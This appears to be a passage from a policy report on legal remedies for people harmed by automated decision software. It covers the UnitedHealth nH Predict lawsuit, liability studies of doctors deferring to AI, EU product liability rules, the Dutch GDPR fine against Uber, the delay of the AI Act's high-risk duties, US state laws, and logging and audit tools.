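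An estimate based on past stays is also doubtful evidence of what a patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable". Some people in the database probably left early because their insurance ran out, so the software's estimates may reflect earlier refusals to pay.

NaviHealth's case managers gathered the records, ran the software and recommended whether to continue care, and a physician made the final decision. According to internal documents obtained by STAT, the company set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping stays within 3 percent of the software's estimates, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent.

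The target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined. One case manager typically had 27 patients. If each had an estimate of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and a 1 percent target would allow fewer than five extra days across all 27, unless some left early. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her partly for missing the target.

UnitedHealth replied that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it never judged staff on this target alone. In 2026 it again told Becker's Hospital Review that physicians, "not AI", determine medical necessity (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Even if this is accurate, the software may still have a great deal of influence, because the physician was working from a file prepared by someone with a reason to agree with the estimate.

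### A lawsuit about who made the decision

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The court dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, since these depend on the insurer's own documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the insurer promised in those documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions.

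The claimants therefore have to prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who would decide, not that nH Predict was inaccurate. The court has not said whether a physician's signature would be enough if the physician almost always followed the estimate. In the SCHUFA case, Europe's top court considered how strongly lenders relied on a score, but an American judge interpreting a contract doesn't have to consider that.

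UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence gathering to cover only whether the software had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its purpose was to supplant physicians' decisions
- the pay, performance reviews and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors
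- the work of the company's internal AI review board
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims.

UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the rules behind the software. This limit makes sense for this claim, because emails and staff targets are better evidence of who decided than code is, but it would be a serious obstacle if the claimants had to show that the estimates were wrong. According to a Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. The increase is consistent with the claimants' account but does not show how many of the denials were wrong.

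*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had been promised. Measuring the loss this way would avoid having to examine every patient's recovery, but a refund of part of the premium could be far less than a nursing home bill. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose ordinary compensation for the broken promises.

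On 1 September 2026 the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth denied liability and pointed out that the court had not certified a class. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the claimants had until 31 December to ask for certification, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has since extended at least one deadline, so a trial could come later, more than four years after the claim began.

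### When liability rewards deference

A case manager who fears missing a target has a reason to follow the software, but a doctor also has to consider how a jury might see the decision. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and two colleagues published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read about a physician who received treatment advice from an AI system. The advice was for either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected it. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants judged whether the physician was liable.

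Physicians who accepted the AI system's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the system recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get similar protection. The researchers concluded that liability might encourage doctors to use AI, whereas many legal scholars had expected it to discourage them.

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied radiologists' legal liability with more than 1,300 participants. In the study's scenario, a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the patient sued.

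| What the AI system did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| Flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who missed a problem were clearly worse off if the AI had found it. If the AI had missed it too, they did not do significantly better than radiologists who had used no AI. Radiologists are therefore mostly under pressure to accept alarms. If only one alarm in 20 is right, a radiologist who follows all of them will order 19 unnecessary follow-ups for each real case. Patients and their insurers pay for those, while the radiologist would bear much of the cost of a missed cancer.

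Telling participants about the system's error rates made them less likely to side with the patient, especially in the brain bleed case. A hospital that measures those rates can therefore protect its staff as well as its patients.

Participants in both experiments read short written cases without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors, and most real claims settle before a jury decides them. The direction of the results is still plausible, because a rejected alarm leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can show to a jury. Doctors will have a stronger legal incentive to defer to the software if following it becomes standard practice, since rejecting it will then also mean departing from what colleagues do. A hospital could offset this by recording the reasons for each override, so that a jury can see why the doctor disagreed with the software.

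### Europe's new product liability rules

A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could instead sue its developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

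The patient has to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This test is harder to apply to a machine learning model than to a simpler product, because one missed tumour does not show that a tumour detector is defective. The patient might have to show that it missed more tumours than the developer had promised, or that it performed badly on a particular group of patients.

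The directive helps with this in two ways. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm
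- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link was likely can ask the court to presume it. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions, but they give claimants help that the Horizon defendants lacked.

The directive's main limitation is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

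| Wrong output | Main loss | Could the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software misses a tumour | Injury | Yes |
| A fraud model flags an honest claimant | Benefit payments | No |
| Screening software rejects a good applicant | A job | No |
| Software ends a patient's nursing care too early, and the patient falls at home | Injury | Possibly, though the developer would argue that the insurer's decision caused it |
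| A false debt leads to a diagnosed depressive illness | Psychological harm | Possibly, if the claimant can prove the cause |

Most of the wrong decisions in benefits, credit and recruitment therefore fall outside it. One reason for the limit is that a single error in widely used software could cause small financial losses to millions of people, and insurers find that kind of risk hard to price. But automated assessments cause this kind of loss most often.

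People in the EU may also be able to claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of data protection law. Someone who lost a benefit because an office used inaccurate data, or automated the decision unlawfully, could claim from the office. They would have to prove the breach and the harm, and the office could avoid liability by showing that it was in no way responsible. A wrong decision that broke no data protection rule would not qualify.

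### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover some of what product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any kind of loss that national law recognises, which in many countries could include lost income or discrimination. Claimants could have sued deployers as well as developers.

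The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove. A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. If a claimant proved a relevant breach that was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court could have presumed that it did. For example, if an employer used a screening tool on applicants it was not designed for, a rejected applicant would still have had to prove the misuse and that the output led to the rejection, but not exactly how the misuse changed the score.

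The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough.

The proposal had a large gap of its own. Its preamble excluded harm that followed from a human assessment if the AI system had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove then, because the claimant can trace the harm to a person's act. But that person may have had little chance to check the output. A benefit office could have used the exclusion to argue that its officer, not its fraud model, had caused the loss. The directive would therefore probably have done little for many of the people it seemed designed to help.

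### Strict liability, negligence or a fund?

| | What the claimant proves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, loss and causation | Careful institutions do not pay | The claimant needs evidence that the institution holds |
| Strict liability | A wrong output or defect, loss and causation | The people who benefit from the software pay for its errors | It may discourage useful software |
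| Compensation fund | Membership of an affected group, and sometimes loss | Fast and cheap for large numbers of people | It may not make anyone more careful |

The earlier example of 100,000 benefit claims shows how the rules differ. The software flagged 5,850 claims, of which 4,950 were honest. Suppose the office stops every flagged payment, which costs each honest claimant £200 on average. For £20 a file, staff could check payroll records first and clear half of the honest claimants. Checking all the flagged files would cost £117,000 and prevent £495,000 of harm, so a reasonable office would do it.

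Under negligence, an office that skipped the check could be liable for the harm the check would have prevented. An office that did the check would owe nothing to the 2,475 honest people whose payments it still stopped. Under strict liability, that office would owe them £495,000 and so would have a reason to look for a better check. Claimants would also not have to argue about what a reasonable office would have done.

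Both rules depend on people claiming. If only one in 50 did, an office that skipped the check would expect to pay £19,800 under strict liability, far less than the £117,000 the check costs. The check would save the office money only if more than about 24 percent of the people whose payments it protected would otherwise have claimed. People who have lost £200 rarely hire a lawyer, so changing the standard of liability may matter less than making it easy to claim.

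A fund can compensate people harmed by a wrong output. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines this way since the 1980s, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A levy on high-risk software could pay for a similar fund, although it is easier to list the known injuries from a vaccine than the ways a fraud model can fail.

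After a benefit error, the office often already knows whom it has wronged, so it could pay without waiting for a claim. In the Child Benefit exercise, the few people HMRC compensated received about £63 on average. Paying the same to all 14,400 or so eligible claimants would have cost around £900,000. People with larger losses, such as rent arrears, could still have claimed the rest.

The wrong people may pay for a compensation fund. British taxpayers have paid more than £1 billion in compensation to sub-postmasters. Fujitsu told MPs in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but a court cannot enforce a moral obligation. A fund could pay the victims first and then recover the money from whichever developer or deployer was at fault. The government would have lawyers and access to records that an individual claimant lacks. But if the deployer were a government department,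 the government would be recovering the money from itself.

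## Can regulators enforce these duties?

People who lose a small sum to a wrong output rarely sue, so a regulator may be the only body that asks the deployer for an explanation. EU data protection regulators can demand records, order an organisation to change its practices and impose fines, and no victim has to hire a lawyer first.

The largest test of these powers against automated decisions is the €824,990,000 fine for Uber that the Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023.

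### What Uber's software did

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how passengers rated them. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software flagged some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The software then acted on these automated assessments.

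The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators coordinate their work, summarised the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, Uber automatically suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and automatically deactivated them permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were suspended or deactivated.

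When a driver takes a detour, a person ought to review the trip before treating it as fraud. The driver may have avoided a closed road, or the passenger may have asked to stop at a pharmacy. Software that has only the route and the fare cannot distinguish these trips from fraud, but a reviewer could ask the driver what happened.

The Dutch authority found two breaches. Uber had let software alone make decisions that seriously affected drivers, which Article 22 generally prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about this. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection regulator, CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026) reports that the lack of information kept drivers from understanding and challenging the decisions.

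News reports give different dates for this. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives 2020 to 2022, but the summary of the regulator's decision, which is the better authority, gives 2018 to 2022.

### How a French complaint reached Amsterdam

Brahim Ben Ali, a driver in France, lost his Uber account in 2019 and gathered testimony from about 170 others, according to TechRepublic's *Uber Fined $966M*. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital rights group, helped him. Its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), says the group's research showed that Uber was deactivating drivers automatically, without warning or a chance to appeal.

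The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL on the drivers' behalf in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The EDPB puts the number of drivers at 171. CNIL could not decide the case itself, because the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. Uber's main EU establishment is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator led the case. CNIL helped to analyse the evidence and examined the draft decision.

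The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. Uber is still contesting both fines, according to *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026).

### Is the fine disproportionate?

For breaches like these, the GDPR caps a large company's fine at 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. Uber was fined €825 million, which is about a week's turnover. The fine is about 1.85 percent of annual turnover, or 46 percent of the maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

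Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet. It told the Associated Press that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). The authority agrees that the breaches have stopped. Uber also told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding.

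Uber's main argument against the size of the fine is that few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If no one else was affected, the fine would exceed €6.5 million per driver. But the figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published its own total, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers lost income.

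The GDPR tells regulators to consider how many people a breach affected and how badly. It also requires that fines act as a deterrent. If 126 drivers had each lost €20,000, their losses would total about €2.5 million. Uber takes in that much every half hour, so a fine of that size would hardly deter it.

Uber has a stronger complaint about the year the authority used. The cap depends on turnover in the financial year before the decision, not at the time of the breach. Uber's 2022 revenue of about $32 billion would have capped the fine at roughly €1.2 billion. A slow investigation of a growing company therefore raises the maximum fine, although the company's conduct is no worse.

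### Seven years from deactivation to fine

Ben Ali waited about seven years for the Dutch authority's decision on automated suspensions. The authority began investigating the data transfers in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, and issued its decision on the suspensions more than five years later. Newman reports that the appeals could take several more years.

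Regulators spend some of this time letting the company see the evidence and answer it, as it is entitled to do, and some of it consulting other regulators. An investigation may also change a company's behaviour before any fine is issued. Uber stopped the practice by 2022, while regulators were already investigating it. The investigation may have prompted the change, but Uber might have made it anyway.

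The delay matters more for other companies, which had little reason to expect a serious penalty until 2026. They may still discount the risk. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far was annulled or under legal challenge. That figure combines annulled fines with fines that courts may well uphold, so it is better evidence of how slowly regulators collect money than of how often they are wrong.

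From April 2027, new EU rules on cross-border cases will normally give the lead authority 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for complex cases. If the 27-month limit had applied from April 2021, the investigation would have had to end by July 2023. However, a deadline does not give an authority more investigators, and a rushed authority might choose simpler cases.

### Who can prove that a person reviewed the case?

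Uber and the Dutch authority disagree about whether a human took part in permanent deactivations, and a driver cannot settle the question because the driver sees only a message that the account is closed. Only Uber has the records of when the software flagged the account, when an employee opened the file, what the employee looked at and when the account closed. If accounts closed within a second of the flag, nobody reviewed them before they closed.

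The GDPR requires an organisation to show that it complies, so missing records should count against it. This is close to the opposite of the English presumption about computers, under which missing records hurt the defendant. In the 2023 Amsterdam case about fraud deactivations, Uber's failure to show what its reviewers were qualified to do helped the drivers. But this burden has no effect until a regulator or court asks the organisation to show that it complies.

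The authority's case was also easier because it found no human involvement at all. If Uber had paid staff to approve every flag, the authority would have had to show that their approval was only a formality, probably from how long they spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the system. According to National Law Review, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to satisfy Article 22, but the Uber decision does not test that view.

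### What the drivers receive

A fine goes to the state, so the drivers will receive none of the €825 million. Data protection regulators can order a company to change what it does but cannot award damages. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

HMRC could restart and backdate the Child Benefit payments it had wrongly stopped. Uber could restore a driver's account but not the fares the driver missed. Regulators could provide a better remedy by ordering the company to have a person re-examine past deactivations, so that wrongly removed drivers could return without suing. This would work only if the company had kept the evidence behind each flag.

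Fines are an even poorer remedy against public bodies. A benefit office pays a fine with public money and has no turnover on which to base the amount. The GDPR also lets countries exempt public bodies from fines altogether. In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority only about one three-hundredth of what it fined Uber. An order to stop a system, or to repay everyone it wrongly charged, would do more for the people affected.

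### What happens when one regulator leads

The one-stop shop spares a company from defending the same practice before many regulators, and a French driver can benefit from a Dutch decision without dealing with a Dutch office. But everyone then depends on the lead authority's staff and priorities. Companies also choose their regulator when they choose where to put their headquarters.

Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* counts 414 cross-border cases and 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025. PPC Land reports that the EDPB warned in July 2026 that the volume of complaints, which AI is partly driving, was stretching regulators. It also reports that the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023. Many complaints are minor or end in a correction, so a low rate of fines does not prove neglect. But someone with a serious complaint can expect to compete with many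 others for the regulator's attention.

Other countries' regulators can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and if the regulators cannot agree, the EDPB makes a binding decision. The other regulators have less influence over whether the lead authority starts an investigation or finishes it promptly. This system does not cover public authorities carrying out their public duties. A French benefit office, for example, answers to the French regulator, which does not have to wait for another country's regulator to act.

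### Why the AI Act's duties now start in December 2027

The AI Act could make some of these cases easier, because it will require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep records and arrange oversight before anyone complains. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, benefits, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

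The regulation's preamble gives the main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that are supposed to enforce the Act and assess compliance. This made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. A developer that tests its system before a standard exists may have to repeat that expensive work afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, defended the proposal in November 2025, saying it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

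This is a reasonable argument for delaying the developers' duties, but a weaker one for delaying the deployers'. A benefit office can train its reviewers, give them enough time and let them overrule the software without a European standard, yet the postponement covers those duties too.

Some systems will also remain exempt after 2027. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The extra 16 months give developers more time to put systems on the market before the duties apply.

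By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes mostly cosmetic, so Brussels has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies will face the same problems in December 2027.

National authorities received their powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that in practice enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their authority. In the meantime the GDPR still applies, and the Dutch data protection authority has already used it to fine Uber.

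### Checking recruitment tools before anyone complains

Rejected job applicants are even less likely than drivers to discover what happened. A driver notices when an account closes, but an applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether software rejected the application or a recruiter was too busy to reply. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board chose automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Regulators will examine how organisations that use candidate screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access.

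National regulators decide whether to join, and the EDPB has said only that the action will start during 2027. The action's value will depend on what participants request from employers. A questionnaire would mostly produce assurances that a human makes the final decision. Records showing how many low-scoring applications a recruiter opened would be better evidence.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has shown that regulators can act earlier still, before a tool is in use. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, it formally warned a company that planned to score and rank job applications with an AI tool. The company had said that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD told it to assess the risks, inform candidates of the tool's role, and make sure that the score did not determine the human's decision in advance.

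The warning carries no penalty, and the AEPD did not have to be certain that the company would break the law. The warning also cannot show whether recruiters will disagree with the tool once they are using it. But the AEPD issued it before anyone lost a job, whereas Uber was fined years after drivers had lost their income.

### City and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. A few states and cities have written their own rules, which differ in what they require and whom they cover.

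| Law | Main requirements | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers must have hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Notice, an explanation of an adverse decision, correction of wrong data and human review | Replaced a broader law in May 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
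| California's privacy regulations | Notice, access to information, and often a choice between opting out and a human appeal | In force, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions |
| California's employment regulations | Discrimination law applies to automated tools, and employers must keep the data for four years | In force since October 2025 |

New York's law has the longest record. An auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum and does not require the employer to stop using the tool. It also does not require audits to cover age or disability, which are central to Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

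In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. They found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace an employer's judgement or carry great weight in it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do either. An employer can avoid publishing anything by saying that its recruiters weigh other factors more heavily, and outsiders cannot check whether this is true.

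The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that three quarters of test calls about these tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These may not all be violations, but the gap is large enough that the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

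Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' effects. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected to the cost and uncertainty. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case. The following month Colorado replaced the 2024 law with the narrower one, which drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law.

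California's privacy regulations have a useful definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the regulations apply to larger businesses, not government agencies, so they would not help someone flagged by a benefit office's software.

California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, gives drivers a separate right to appeal a deactivation. In April 2026 a drivers' organisation sued Uber for allegedly ignoring that right (Wallace, 2026, *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*).

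The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look at withholding some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of these laws.

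Companies reasonably object to following different definitions in every state, and a single federal law could solve that. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and overriding state laws without replacing them would remove the right to human review along with the inconsistency. Rejected applicants would then have to rely mostly on ordinary discrimination law, and therefore on the kind of evidence that Mobley is still trying to obtain.

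### Registers, logs and audits

Two complaints in two years is unsurprising when the people affected do not know that software judged them. They may not know their rights either. In a survey by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know that they could ask for a human when an automated system decides about them. Regulators have other tools that rely less on complaints.

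| Tool | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Which systems exist and what they are for | Deployers leave out systems or important details |
| Mandatory log | What the software and the reviewer did in one case | The log omits the reviewer's actions, or the deployer deletes it too soon |
| Independent audit | How often the system and its reviewers are wrong, and about whom | The auditor tests the wrong thing or wants to please the client |

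Under the AI Act, developers will have to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database. Public authorities must also register their use of them, although entries on policing and border control will not be public. Because some lawmakers were concerned about paperwork, the Digital Omnibus simplified the entry for developers who conclude that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not in fact high-risk. These developers still have to register the system. Otherwise, a developer could take its system out of public view by deciding that the strict rules did not apply.

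A register could have shown French drivers that software was suspending people, though not whether a particular fraud flag was wrong. Few drivers would have thought to look, so telling them directly is better. Since October 2026, Spanish employers have generally had to tell employees in writing if they use automated systems, and explain the criteria if those systems affect working conditions. Failing to do so is only a minor offence, according to Mondaq.

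Logs address the dispute over proof. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for a case like Uber's. Ben Ali lost his account in 2019, the complaint followed in 2020, and the Dutch investigation of the data transfers began in 2021. Under that rule, a company could lawfully have deleted the logs before any investigator asked for them. California's four-year requirement would probably have been long enough.

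Keeping every trip and rating for four years would create a privacy risk. For most purposes, it would be enough to record the flag, the evidence behind it, when a reviewer opened the file, what the reviewer consulted and what they decided. The Act's general logging rule covers events in the system, so a log could comply without showing whether the reviewer looked at anything before clicking "approve".

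Auditors can use these records without examining every case. Suppose a company says a person reviews every deactivation, but in 5 percent of cases nobody opened the file. A random sample of 60 cases would include at least one of these about 95 percent of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5 percent. At an hour per case, the audit would take one person less than two weeks. A single unopened file would disprove the company's claim, though estimating how common the problem was would take a larger sample.

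The auditor has to choose the sample. If the company chose it, it could pick 60 well-documented cases, and the audit would not show how well it had documented the rest. New York requires auditors to be independent, but the employer or the software vendor usually selects and pays them. A regulator could instead appoint auditors and charge deployers a fee, as long as it had the power to check that the log was complete.
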